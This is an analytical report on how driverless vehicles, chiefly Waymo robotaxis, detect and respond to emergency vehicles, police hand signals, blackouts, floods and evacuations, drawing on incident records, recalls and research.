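Flashing lights can also make it harder for a camera system to detect the vehicle carrying them. In *PaniCar*, Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025) used the front camera of a Tesla Model 3 to film a car with its emergency lights off, then on. They ran the video through four widely used object detectors, which give each object a confidence score between 0 and 1. With the lights off, the scores stayed above 0.9. With them on, the scores fluctuated and fell below 0.4 in three of the detectors. In the most striking pair of frames, one detector's confidence score for the car fell from 0.98 to 0.03.

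The cause was flare, which changed the car's colours in the image. In a recording from another camera, the scores rose and fell about 1.3 times a second, in time with the lamp. The effect was worst in the dark. Tracking software, which links detections from frame to frame, did not fill the gaps.

Vacalebri-Lloret's detector worked better at night because darkness makes the lamp easier to find, even though it makes the vehicle carrying it harder to recognise. A sensible system would therefore treat a flashing light as evidence of a vehicle, even when the vehicle detector finds none.

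Feldman and colleagues found that existing methods of removing flare were too slow and did little to improve detection. They instead used a neural network to remove the flare and passed the cleaned image to a retrained copy of the detector, while the original detector kept running on the original image. With two of the detectors, this raised average confidence by 0.20 and the lowest scores by 0.33, at 30 to 50 frames per second. The scores were still lower than they would be without the lights.

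The researchers began this work because of 16 crashes in which Teslas with Autopilot engaged hit parked emergency vehicles. Autopilot is a driver-assistance system, so a human driver was supposed to supervise it, and investigators identified distraction as a primary cause. The team had no access to Tesla's detector, so the experiments show only a possible contributing cause. When told of the results, NHTSA replied that it knew of driver-assistance systems that had responded badly to emergency lights in some circumstances.

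Driver-assistance systems have trouble with stationary vehicles in general. In a letter about fatal crashes in San Antonio and Philadelphia, the NTSB (2026), which investigates crashes in the US, asked Ford to keep automatic emergency braking on when its hands-free system is in use. It also listed weak driver monitoring and drunk driving among the safety issues. These crashes are poor evidence about robotaxis, which have no driver to become distracted and usually carry lidar and radar as well as cameras.

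### Predicting the path and making way

Once the system has located the ambulance, it has to predict where the ambulance will go and how other road users will react. *SIREN-Bench* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulated seven kinds of encounter, including an ambulance passing between two queues and one crossing a junction against a red light. It compared seven trained prediction models with a baseline that assumes every vehicle keeps its current speed and direction.

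The simple assumption was the most accurate, with an average error of 1.44 metres over the next five seconds, compared with 1.88 metres for the best trained model. By the end of the five seconds, the simple assumption's average error had grown to 3.7 metres, roughly the width of a lane. Most methods had the most difficulty with an ambulance crossing a stop-sign junction with other traffic in it.

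The models had been trained on ordinary driving and not on the simulated encounters, so the result is a reason for caution about using them unchanged. Models trained on such encounters might still predict them well. Zhu and colleagues also used only one recording of each encounter for this test, and the simulated sensors were on the ambulance instead of the car making way.

Lidar-based detectors scored about 0.42 out of 1 when traffic was making way for an ambulance, compared with 0.62 when the ambulance ran a red light. Cars that are pulling over sit close together at odd angles, so a driverless car's detectors may be weakest when accurate detection matters most.

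General-purpose models that interpret video did no better at judging danger. When five of them sorted 105 videos into normal driving, near misses and collisions, the most accurate got 70% right by labelling every video normal.

The choice of manoeuvre depends on these predictions. Pulling over may be unnecessary if the ambulance is about to turn off, and it may cause a crash if a car beside the driverless vehicle is heading for the same stretch of kerb. The vehicle also has to keep checking the space it is moving into, because a cyclist can ride into that space after the first check.

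Resuming driving is easier than making way, but the car can still move off too soon. Fire engines often travel in groups, and the siren of one that has just passed can drown out the next. A detector that keeps reporting a siren for a few seconds after it stops scores slightly worse on detection, but the delay is useful here because it gives the car a reason to wait in case another engine is following.

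### Hand signals and authority

In manual traffic control, a person directs traffic with hand signals, flares or cones instead of traffic lights and signs. An officer's raised hand can override a green light, so a car can identify the light correctly and still do the wrong thing. The driving system has to recognize the gesture, determine whether the person has authority and whether the gesture is meant for this car, and then store the instruction.

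Reading the gesture is the best-studied part. Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *When Stopping Fails*, describe a recogniser that was right almost 97% of the time and took about 0.625 seconds per decision, in controlled conditions with a fixed set of gestures. That sounds high, but a system deciding afresh every 0.625 seconds makes 96 decisions a minute. If its errors were independent, the chance of a minute without one would be:

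0.97⁹⁶ ≈ 5%

Errors in reading an officer's gestures tend to cluster, since a bad viewing angle spoils several readings in a row, but a car that acted on every reading would still waver between stopping and going. *RSC-GestureNet* (2026) holds back unreliable readings and suppresses rapid changes in the readings while the officer's arms move between positions. It uses only past video frames, as a car on the road must. *GestureFuse* (2026) identifies the gesture in the middle frame of a clip, so a car using it would presumably have to wait for the frames that follow.

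The data used to train software to read police gestures has weaknesses. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) criticises a dataset of 21 videos, some filmed indoors, in which people act out eight Chinese police gestures. The dataset's labels start late to give software more time, which may train a model to respond late. A newer dataset, CTPGesture v2, also labels which way the officer is facing, which matters because the same raised arm can stop one stream of traffic and leave another free to go.

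A driverless vehicle needs to identify both what a gesture means and whether the person making it has the authority to direct traffic. Mahdi, Rezaei and Merat (2026), in *Gesture Matters*, sorted pedestrians' gestures in real traffic into stop, go, thanks or greeting, and no gesture, with 87% accuracy. A pedestrian's "go" may look much like an officer's, but only the officer can direct a car through a red light. Tandon and colleagues recommend that the recogniser pass on separate confidence estimates for the gesture's meaning and the person's authority to give it.

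The planner could then require stronger evidence before obeying a "go" gesture at a red light than before obeying a "stop" gesture at a green one, because wrongly entering a junction can cause a collision, while wrongly stopping usually causes a delay. But the threshold for stopping can't be too low, because a car that stops for every raised hand can block an ambulance.

A driverless car needs to remember an officer's order to stop when a passing van blocks its view of the officer. If its software considers only what is currently visible, it will lose the order and respond to a green light instead. Something similar seems to have happened in a collision that preceded one of Waymo's November 2026 recalls, when an officer directing a robotaxi was temporarily hidden, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

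One remedy is to keep a stop order in force until the officer, or someone else with authority, releases the car. A green light should not count as a release, because the officer's order already outranked it. If the officer leaves without releasing the car, however, it would stay at the junction indefinitely. A time limit would prevent that, but the car could move while the order still applies if the limit is too short, or obstruct the junction if it is too long. When it is unclear whether the order still applies, a remote assistance worker could decide, if they can see enough of the junction.

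### What developers claim and what tests show

Waymo has described its work on emergency vehicles for almost a decade. Waymo's *Recognizing the sights and sounds of emergency vehicles* (2017) announced tests with police and fire crews in Chandler, Arizona. Fortune (2017) reported the company's claim that its new microphones could pick up sirens up to twice as far away as its old ones could, though this doesn't give their actual range. Waymo's *Scenes from the street, August 2017* (2017) described how a car on the road waited at a green light while an ambulance crossed from the right.

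Waymo (2024) said its cars could detect emergency vehicles and sirens and respond in real time to responders' hand signals. The testing company TÜV SÜD assessed Waymo's programme for emergency responders and found it consistent with industry standards. According to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Leads the Way Again with 1st First Responder Program* (2024), TÜV SÜD took part in closed-course tests and confirmed that the cars could recognise officers' instructions and handle active accident scenes.

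A closed-course test is better evidence than a company's word, but it only shows what a car can do under arranged conditions, not how often it fails in traffic. NHTSA's letter of July 2026 documented such failures on public roads. To compare the test results with those failures, we would need to know how many emergency vehicles the cars met and how often they made way in time.

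## How often have driverless vehicles got in the way of emergency responders?

Nobody has published a reliable figure for how often driverless vehicles obstruct emergency responders. The public record consists of fire department reports, complaints to city officials, bystander videos and recall filings. It shows that the problem has lasted more than four years despite repeated software changes, but not whether human drivers do any better.

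### San Francisco in 2022 and 2023

Much of the early record comes from San Francisco, where Cruise and Waymo were the main operators. In June 2022, a driverless Cruise car ran a stop sign towards a fire engine answering a call and halted in the middle of the junction. The engine got past, but the crew wrote in a fire department report that the car's position would have been unsafe if several units had been responding. Between May 29 and the end of that year, the city logged 92 emergency calls about driverless cars, according to Newser's *This City's Self-Driving Cars Are Causing Oodles of 911 Calls* (2023).

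Mission Local (2023) reported that the fire department had documented 55 cases of interference by August 8, 2023, most of them since May. Crews filed these as "Unusual Occurrence" reports until June, when the department renamed the reports "Autonomous Vehicle Incident". The count of 55 was probably too low. According to CarScoops, an official wrote on an April report that many more incidents were going unreported and that this one was "number 3 today".

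The City and County of San Francisco's *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023) reports almost 600 unexpected stops since driverless service began, probably a fraction of the total. Unexpected stops are a broader problem than obstructing emergency responders. Cruise and Waymo did not disclose how often their cars stopped unexpectedly or impeded responders.

By October 2023, the city's emergency managers were sending the companies the location of each active fire scene and the distance to keep from it. The county transportation authority, SFCTA (2023), thought it was too early to know whether the companies' changes would prevent interference.

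### The Austin shooting

On March 1, 2026, a gunman opened fire near a beer garden on West Sixth Street in Austin, Texas. The first emergency call came in at 1:58am. About eight minutes later, a Waymo robotaxi stopped in the middle of Nueces Street and blocked an ambulance on its way to the victims. The ambulance had to take another route. Roger Patterson, a commander in the ambulance service, gave this account to city council committees on April 29, according to the Austin Chronicle.

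A bystander's widely shared video shows the robotaxi inching forward as a police car pulls up behind it. An officer gets out and talks to Waymo through the robotaxi's speaker. Waymo confirmed that the car had been on its way to pick up a rider near the shooting, as reported in Axios' *Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting*.

Accounts differ on who then moved the car. Axios reported that it drove away into a parking garage after at least a minute. The Texas Tribune reported that the officer got in and drove it there, within a minute and a half of arriving. An ambulance service spokesperson said the officer "was able to quickly move the vehicle", which fits the Tribune's version slightly better. If the officer did have to drive, talking to the company was not enough to clear the street, and a police officer had to spend time moving a car during a mass shooting.

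A second blockage followed a few minutes later and received much less attention. Firefighters had set up a corridor for ambulances between Sixth and Seventh streets, but four or five Waymo cars were lined up at Sixth and Guadalupe with ambulances queuing behind them. Firefighters and police tried for several minutes to wave the cars through. The cars sat through several cycles of the traffic light and moved only after responders contacted Waymo's remote assistance.

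The companies were supposed to keep their vehicles away by setting up an emergency geofence, an electronic order for driverless vehicles to leave an area and stay out of it. City staff expected it to reach about 1,000 feet (300 metres) from a major scene. The companies did not set it up quickly, and Patterson said it was significantly smaller than expected.

Early coverage described one robotaxi, but officials later spoke of as many as five. If the car on Nueces Street was separate from those at Sixth and Guadalupe, the total was five or six. The Chronicle reports four deaths and the Tribune three, because only the Chronicle counts the gunman. Both report 15 injured.

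City officials said that the blockage on Nueces Street did not affect patient care or the overall response, and the ambulance service's spokesperson said it had interfered only briefly with one ambulance. That is credible, since the ambulance could take another street. But these statements do not establish what happened to the patients waiting for the ambulances that queued at Sixth and Guadalupe.

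No one has published how many seconds any ambulance was delayed. The minute and a half in the Tribune's account is the time between the officer's arrival and the car's removal, and the ambulance may have turned away before or during that time. In the second blockage, responders spent "several minutes" giving hand signals and then had to contact Waymo, so the total wait may have been longer.

Waymo did not send anyone to the April meeting. It told the Chronicle that it had already answered officials' questions and given them a "detailed and confidential overview", including lessons learned and planned improvements to its emergency procedures. Waymo has therefore not publicly explained why the first car stopped where it did or why the others did not respond to hand signals.

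Austin's responders had seen both problems before. A police lieutenant told the committees that the cars had struggled to follow people directing traffic since July 2023, and obeyed traffic signals more than officers. In October 2025, a Waymo entered a fire scene, backed over a hose and got stuck when the hose filled with pressurised water.

### NHTSA's letter and its aftermath

In a March 2026 speech, the head of NHTSA called cars that stopped in their lane for no apparent reason "odd and annoying", and distinguished them from cars that did something "genuinely unsafe". NHTSA was much harsher in its July 8 letter to developers, writing that a vehicle that cannot safely interact with responders is a danger to the public, and that obstructing them is more than "a minor software anomaly".

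The agency called the inability to handle emergency scenes a "functional insufficiency", an engineering term for a system that may be working exactly as designed but whose design is inadequate for the situations it meets. The agency also refused to treat emergency scenes as "edge cases". San Francisco's figures support this position, since the city's busiest fire engine went to about 9,100 calls a year, or 25 a day. A fleet of hundreds of robotaxis in the city will meet fire engines often, even if any one of them seldom does.

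The letter does not say how many incidents NHTSA had documented, when they happened or whose vehicles were involved. NHTSA, which has access to more information than the public, judged that there was a "clear pattern", but nobody can calculate a rate from that judgement.

NHTSA said it would schedule meetings with developers by the end of July to hear their solutions. A week after the letter, its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said the meetings were still weeks away. He pointed out that crews do not bring extra people to an emergency to deal with stranded cars, according to Transport Topics (2026). There seems to be no public account of what the developers promised.

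At the end of July, NHTSA opened a public docket for comments on its first new technical guidance for driverless vehicles since 2017, which will cover emergency responders and remote assistance. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) also reports a three-year, $5 million partnership between NHTSA and an affiliate of SAE International to develop a national performance standard. NHTSA later held a working session on responders as part of its work on the guidance.

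These steps could eventually lead to a clear requirement, but none of them obliged developers to change their vehicles in 2026. Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update* describes the letter as part of a policy of supporting the industry's expansion and openly criticising the industry when problems appear.

### The freeway ban and recalls of November 2026

On November 6, 2026, a Waymo robotaxi in San Francisco tried to drive past a police traffic break on Interstate 280. In a traffic break, one or more patrol cars turn on their lights and weave slowly across all the lanes to hold back the traffic behind them. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that this usually gives crews ahead time to remove debris or clear a crash. The robotaxi briefly drove onto the shoulder to get past, and an officer swerved in front of it to make it slow down.

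A traffic break is a form of manual traffic control that doesn't use hand signals. Drivers from outside California may never have seen one. Hogan was confused by the first one but still slowed down and stayed behind the police. A robotaxi that gets past the police could reach people on foot who believe the road behind them is closed.

The day before, three Waymo cars had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred the company's driverless cars from all the state's freeways on November 11. The department called them an "imminent hazard" because they kept entering construction zones, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). A spokesperson said the traffic break also contributed to the decision, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026).

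Waymo had already tried to keep its cars out of closed construction zones. The Washington Times (2026) reported that they drove into such zones around Phoenix once on April 11 and five times on April 19, and that seven did so in the San Francisco Bay Area on May 18. The company paused freeway rides and recalled its software in June. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo wrote that the cars might fail to recognise a construction zone, or might give too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. Waymo resumed freeway rides later in the year, and its cars again drove into closed construction zones.

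Waymo also suspended freeway rides in its other markets but continued to operate on ordinary streets. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the company called the episodes "largely isolated incidents". The DMV has given no date for lifting the ban. It first wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

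On November 19, Waymo filed two recalls with NHTSA. Each appears to cover its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The recall concerning closed freeway lanes followed eight incidents between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9. Waymo had no permanent fix, so it kept the cars off freeways.

The other recall dealt with manual traffic control at junctions, after the collision in which a robotaxi lost sight of the officer directing it. Claims Journal reported that Waymo finished that update on November 6, the day of the traffic break. A car with the update may still respond wrongly to a patrol car zigzagging ahead of it, even if it follows an officer's directions at a junction.

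Most of these events involved roadworks, not emergencies, so they should not be counted as cases of obstructed responders. They are still relevant because fire and police crews also close lanes with cones. Even without a rate, the sequence of events shows that the cars kept entering closed lanes after a recall meant to prevent it.

### Why the reports do not add up to a rate

A rate needs two numbers:

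obstruction rate = times a vehicle obstructed responders ÷ times it encountered them

A fleet that obstructed responders 20 times would produce the same 20 news stories whether it had encountered them 1,000 times, a failure rate of 2%, or 100,000 times, a rate of 0.02%. Miles driven are a poor substitute for the number of encounters, because cars near a hospital meet more ambulances per mile than cars on quiet streets.

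The number of obstructions depends on what counts as one. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1543* (2026) is a single entry for the Austin shooting, but the same event could just as well be counted as two blockages or as many as six cars.

The number of recorded incidents also depends on who reports them. Austin's public dashboard had logged 248 reports since 2023 by the time of the Chronicle's article, but nobody independently verifies the submissions, and it counts collisions, near misses, stalled cars and ignored police directions together. A city with no dashboard and no fire department form will appear to have no problem. San Francisco's new form may have encouraged crews to report incidents that they previously would not have reported.

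A count based on viral clips would be skewed in a different way, towards short, strange scenes that a bystander was close enough to film. Millions of people could have watched one car block one ambulance in Austin within days. The second blockage involved more vehicles and probably lasted longer, but it became widely known only when officials described it eight weeks later. The attempt to pass the traffic break also went viral, while the three closed-lane incidents of November 9 came to light through recall documents.

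Reports may have increased simply because the fleet has grown quickly. The table gives the number of Waymo vehicles in official documents and the number of reports expected each month if the June 2024 fleet had produced ten a month and the rate per vehicle had stayed the same. The figures come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), a recall acknowledgement from NHTSA (2026), and Rivers.

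| Date | Vehicles | Monthly reports at a constant rate |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | 672 | 10 |
| November 2024 | 1,212 | 18 |
| January 2026 | 3,067 | 46 |
| June 2026 | 3,871 | 58 |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | 67 |

These fleet sizes are approximate, since each document covers vehicles with particular hardware or software. They also do not show how far each car drove or whether it worked in a city centre. But the fleet grew by only about a quarter between January and June 2026. If NHTSA's files show that incidents rose much faster than that in the months before its letter, the larger fleet alone would not explain the increase.

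The largest gap is the lack of an equal count for human drivers, who also freeze in front of fire engines or fail to hear sirens. A rough calculation shows how much this matters. In 2022, driverless cars covered 7 million miles in San Francisco, about 0.2% of all the miles driven there, according to SFCTA's *Transportation Authority holds autonomous vehicle hearing*. The fire department wrote about 50 reports of interference in the first seven months of 2023. If the driverless share of miles was still 0.2%, human drivers would have matched that rate by obstructing firefighters this many times over the same months:

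50 × 99.8 ÷ 0.2 ≈ 25,000

If the driverless share had grown to 1%, the figure would be about 5,000. Either number sounds high, and driverless cars may have been much worse than human drivers, but neither number is enough to establish that. Firefighters have little reason to write a report each time a human driver is slow to pull over, and the busiest engine alone made thousands of trips a year. A fair comparison would count the same behaviour by both kinds of driver, and preferably how long each one stayed in the way, since a human driver will usually move when a firefighter shouts.

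In September 2023, Representatives Nancy Pelosi and Kevin Mullin asked NHTSA to collect data on interference with emergency responders, blocked lanes and vehicles that staff had to retrieve, according to the Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin (2023). Companies would have had to count these incidents, so the data would no longer have depended on complaints. Calculating a rate of interference would also have required the total number of encounters with responders.

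### Crash rates measure something else

Waymo says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers and 82% fewer injury-causing crashes. Even if both figures are right, they don't measure how often the cars obstruct responders. The robotaxi on Nueces Street hit nobody, so it would not count towards a crash rate. Waymo's statement that the incidents on closed freeways caused no collisions or injuries is similarly irrelevant to a police officer trying to keep a road empty.

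Crash counts and reports of problems can differ widely, as they do in Austin. Travis County, which includes most of the city, had 15,872 crashes in 2024, and the city recorded two crashes involving a self-driving car that year. But by March 2026, the city's dashboard listed 230 reports of problems with self-driving cars since 2023.

A driverless car that stops whenever it is unsure will probably hit fewer things but block more ambulances. If a patient does worse because of the delay, nobody will record the harm as a traffic injury.

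The crash figures do matter to the wider question of whether robotaxis save lives, since fewer crashes also mean fewer people who need an ambulance. Weighing that benefit against obstruction would require an estimate of the harm on the other side:

harm from obstruction = number of obstructions × average delay × harm per minute of delay

The count of obstructions is incomplete, and the Austin accounts give only rough durations for two blockages. The harm caused by each minute of delay also varies greatly between patients. A two-minute delay may make no difference to someone with a broken wrist but could be fatal for someone bleeding heavily from a gunshot wound.

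## What happens to a driverless fleet in a blackout or a mass evacuation?

One event can stop hundreds of driverless cars at once, even if each is working as designed. On December 20, 2025, a blackout put out traffic lights across San Francisco, and Waymo's robotaxis stopped for two minutes or longer 1,593 times. Waymo has since started taking its cars off the road before forecast storms. That keeps the streets clearer, but people who rely on robotaxis may have no way to leave.

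### The blackout of December 2025

The power cut began with a fire at a PG&E substation and affected 130,000 homes and businesses, about a third of the city. Police had to direct traffic, and the city's emergency managers advised people to stay at home.

Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that Saturday, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. Others stopped at or in the middle of junctions, some with their hazard lights blinking. A resident of the Mission District told Fortune that five had crowded the junction outside his apartment, and that his Uber driver had to swerve through them to pick him up.

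*SB 1246* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Transportation's analysis of a California bill, reports 1,593 stops of at least two minutes, while SFCTA describes more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. The figure probably counts stops rather than cars, because one car can stop many times and Waymo had only about 2,500 cars in all its cities, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*. The stops add up to at least 53 hours of standing cars (1,593 × 2 minutes). The true total is unknown because Waymo declined to tell a city hearing in March 2026 how long its cars had obstructed traffic.

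At least three robotaxis directly hindered emergency responders, according to SFCTA. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. Dispatchers called Waymo's emergency-responder hotline 31 times to get cars moved, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually contacted Waymo's chief executive to demand that the company clear the streets.

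Waymo suspended service that evening, had its cars pull over and park, and brought them back to depots in waves. Its roadside crews and tow trucks retrieved 62 cars, and responders had to move two, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). Rides resumed on Sunday afternoon.

### How caution became a queue

Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) pointed out that Waymo at first blamed the scale of the outage without explaining why its cars had stayed put for so long. Waymo later explained that a car at a dark traffic light sometimes sends a request to a remote assistance worker to confirm that it can go. The company introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages. With traffic lights out across the city, the requests came in faster than the workers could answer them.

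A support staff large enough for unrelated problems can be too small when every car has the same problem at once. Suppose each of 1,000 cars requests help once an hour, at a random time. That makes about 17 requests a minute, and if each takes 30 seconds, eight or nine workers are busy on average. If dark traffic lights make each car request help again after five minutes of driving, the fleet can make about 180 requests a minute.

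Waymo had 70 remote workers for about 3,000 cars nationwide, according to KQED. If all 70 served these 1,000 cars, they could handle 140 requests a minute. While they are constantly busy, 140 cars a minute drive off again, so each car completes a cycle of driving and waiting every 1,000 ÷ 140 = 7.1 minutes on average. It drives for five of those minutes and is stationary for the rest:

mean wait, including the answer = 1,000 ÷ 140 − 5 = 2.1 minutes

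The table varies the assumptions.

| Driving time between requests | Time per request | Mean wait | Cars standing at any moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 min | 30 s | 2.1 min | 300 |
| 2 min | 30 s | 5.1 min | 720 |
| 5 min | 60 s | 9.3 min | 650 |
| 2 min | 60 s | 12.3 min | 860 |

In the second row, nearly three-quarters of the fleet is stopped, although no car has broken down. These figures are averages, and a car at the back of a badly managed queue could wait much longer.

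A company can shorten the queue by taking cars off the road. If each car drives for five minutes between requests and each answer takes 30 seconds, a lasting queue forms only above about 770 cars (140 × 5.5). Parking 300 of the 1,000 cars would nearly clear it. If each car drives for only two minutes between requests, the threshold falls to 350 cars, and the company would have to park most of the fleet.

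Waymo chose to reduce the number of requests. It announced a software update that gives cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". In the example, if each car requested help only once every ten minutes of driving, the 70 workers would receive at most 95 requests a minute, which they could handle.

Fewer checks could also let more mistakes through. Waymo told the hearing that its cars had made the 7,000 crossings without incident. If the crossings were independent, the true incident rate would be below about 1 in 2,300 with 95% confidence. But workers had presumably confirmed some of the crossings, so the record doesn't measure how safely the cars cross without help.

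Outsiders have no real figures to replace the assumed rates of requests for remote help. US Senator Markey questioned seven developers of driverless vehicles and reported that they refused to disclose how often their remote workers intervene (Markey, 2026).

### What the critics said

Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that Waymo's trouble in the blackout looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. He thought Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as its cars began having trouble. The queue calculation supports him on timing, but an early suspension works only if the cars can park nearby. Sending them all back to the depot takes them through more junctions without working traffic lights. His distinction between operations and software is less clear, because the software generated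 the requests and Waymo responded partly by changing it.

Koopman told Insurance Journal that regulators would be "derelict" if they did not now demand proof that robotaxis could handle an earthquake. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA, called for backup remote operations in case of a catastrophic failure. Both said companies should need additional permits once their fleets passed a certain size.

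In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, published by the Stanford Center for Internet and Society, Smith pointed to pictures of robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. He speculated that the power cut might have disrupted the cars' wireless connections, that the cars might have rejected everything the remote workers suggested, or that Waymo might have managed its queue of requests badly. Waymo later confirmed that there was a backlog, but did not explain how it had decided which requests to handle first.

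The order in which workers answer cars matters when the cars block one another. If five robotaxis are stopped nose to tail and the front one is answered last, the first four answers don't get any cars moving. The cars behind may then have to send new requests because the traffic has changed. If 30% of answers go to cars that cannot move, the 70 workers release only 98 cars a minute, and the mean wait in the first row of the table rises from 2.1 to 5.2 minutes.

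Smith suggested that a company might have to free particular cars before others, which is difficult if it treats each car as independent. Waymo told the March hearing that it was creating a triage system for operational problems, but declined to tell supervisors when it would have more capacity. Smith also argued that a car may belong at Level 3 of driving automation instead of Level 4 if it simply stops in a live lane to wait for help when a human driver would not. At Level 3, a person must be ready to take over.

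### How many vehicles one person can supervise

More staff would shorten the queue, but the number needed depends on what they are asked to do. Bogg and Birrell (2025), in *Overloaded, underloaded or in control*, asked 24 people to watch between three and nine simulated vehicles in a suburban setting modelled on Coventry, England. Participants only identified vehicles that might need help and passed them to a separate operator, without steering or advising the vehicles themselves. Most earlier studies had combined watching with intervening, and estimates of how many vehicles one person could supervise ranged from two to twelve.

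Participants were most aware of what was happening when watching five vehicles, and monitored best with five to seven. With three, they tended to micromanage and hand over vehicles unnecessarily. Bogg and Birrell report that people could cope with temporary surges to nine without a significant drop in performance, but Coventry University's *How many self-driving vehicles can one person monitor at the same time?* (2025) describes a considerable drop at nine. The participants were experienced drivers with little practice at monitoring, and they took 13 seconds on average to respond.

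Waymo's figures come to about 43 cars per remote worker. That is not directly comparable, because its workers answer requests instead of watching continuously, and some of the 3,000 cars are off the road at any time. The California bill proposed at least one worker for every five robotaxis. In June 2026 the Assembly Committee on Transportation recommended dropping that ratio, partly because it interpreted the same research as showing that higher ratios are still safe. The experiment tested no more than nine vehicles, so it does not justify 43 cars per worker or, for workers who answer requests, a minimum of one worker for every five cars.

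In the queue example, one worker for every five cars would mean 200 workers, who could answer 400 requests a minute. That would be just enough even if the cars drove for only two minutes between requests. On an ordinary day, about 190 of those workers would have nothing to do. A reserve that the company could call in within minutes would be cheaper, but it might be too small if two cities needed it at once.

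### The gridlock of July 4, 2026

San Francisco's Fourth of July fireworks resembled an evacuation more closely, because a large crowd tried to leave one area at once. The mayor's office put the crowd at more than 100,000, according to Gazetteer SF. KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026) reported that more than 30 Waymos got stuck in the only parking area for the show and blocked it for hours.

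Lurie wrote to the state's transportation secretary that the cars had struggled with traffic and pedestrians even before the fireworks began. He wrote that by the end of the show they had stopped in travel lanes, and that the gridlock had trapped city shuttle buses. KTVU's *Gridlock, fog frustrate many in San Francisco on July 4* quoted reports from drivers at a standstill past 1:30 a.m. So many people leaving at once would probably have caused a jam even without robotaxis, and nobody has published an estimate of how much the robotaxis added to it.

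Sam Gebler, who heads the local firefighters' union, described a chain reaction in which one robotaxi that can't handle a situation turns all those queuing behind it into "paperweights", according to KQED. Human drivers behind a stalled car would usually edge around it.

Some of the robotaxis also ran out of charge. The Next Web's *Waymo’s robotaxis stalled, snarled traffic, and drove into fireworks on July 4* (2026) reports several such cars, and BGR's *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* describes them stopping in the middle of the road. An electric car's computers, sensors and air conditioning keep drawing power while it is stationary. If they draw 3 kilowatts, a car that gets stuck with 10 kilowatt-hours left will run out of charge in 3 hours and 20 minutes. Remote assistance cannot help it after that, and a tow truck has to get through the same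 jam to reach it.

Keeping the vehicles charged would be a larger problem in a long evacuation. The drive to safety may be much longer than a city ride, and a blackout could shut down the depot's chargers.

### Flooded roads

Waymo's cars have mistaken impassable water for passable water, and the reverse. On April 20, 2026, an unoccupied Waymo in San Antonio, Texas, detected impassable floodwater on a road with a 40 mph speed limit, slowed down and drove in. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles because they might slow but not stop for flooding on faster roads, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

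Waymo had no final fix when it filed the recall. On the day of the incident, it had used weather-related controls and map changes to keep its whole fleet away from faster roads with a high risk of flooding. It also temporarily suspended service in San Antonio, according to Transport Topics.

On November 18, 2026, a Waymo in San Francisco stopped in one of the only passable lanes on Oak Street, where water was spouting from manholes. It should probably have kept going. A bystander complained that it was blocking the shallowest lane (Barmann, 2026, *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street*). A passenger elsewhere in the city said his Waymo had pulled over more than ten times during an hour and a half, and that he could no longer connect to support.

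Setting a car to stop more readily at floodwater will strand fewer passengers but block more roads. Measuring depth better would reduce both errors, but a camera shows only the surface of muddy water, and the road underneath may have washed away.

Waymo has increasingly avoided the problem by withdrawing its cars. It reduced its fleet before the storm of November 18 and paused the service at around 11 a.m., according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service* (2026). The next pause came earlier, at 4 a.m. on November 23, when the company stopped Bay Area rides before a forecast storm and exceptionally high tides, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026).

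### Escape roads

Operators can withdraw their cars before a storm that is forecast days ahead. A wildfire may give only an hour's warning, and an earthquake almost none, so the cars will be wherever their passengers have taken them.

An earthquake may also cut the mobile network. In the queue example, the workers could then handle no requests, and any car that asked for help would stay where it was. If each car asked at random times, once per five minutes of driving on average, 63% of the fleet would have stopped after five minutes and 95% after fifteen. A driverless car that might lose its connection therefore needs a way to get off the road without advice.

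Stopped cars are most harmful where there are few other routes. If a road's only outbound lane carries 1,500 cars an hour, a car that blocks it for 20 minutes holds up 500 others. Human drivers also block roads. During the Palisades Fire in Los Angeles in January 2025, people stuck in traffic left their cars and fled on foot, and a bulldozer had to push the cars aside so fire engines could get through. A robotaxi could in principle drive on after its passengers fled, if they closed the doors and the road ahead was clear.

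In a hurricane evacuation, officials may reverse the inbound lanes of a motorway so that all lanes lead away from the coast. A driverless car relying on an old map would treat the reversed lanes as forbidden or, if heading towards the coast, could meet evacuees head-on. One map update can reach every car in a fleet, as Waymo's flood restrictions did. But officials would have to tell the company before reversing the lanes, and the cars would still need to obey cones and police where the map was wrong. Waymo's cars could not have used a reversed freeway in California in late November 2026, because the state had barred them from freeways after they entered closed lanes.

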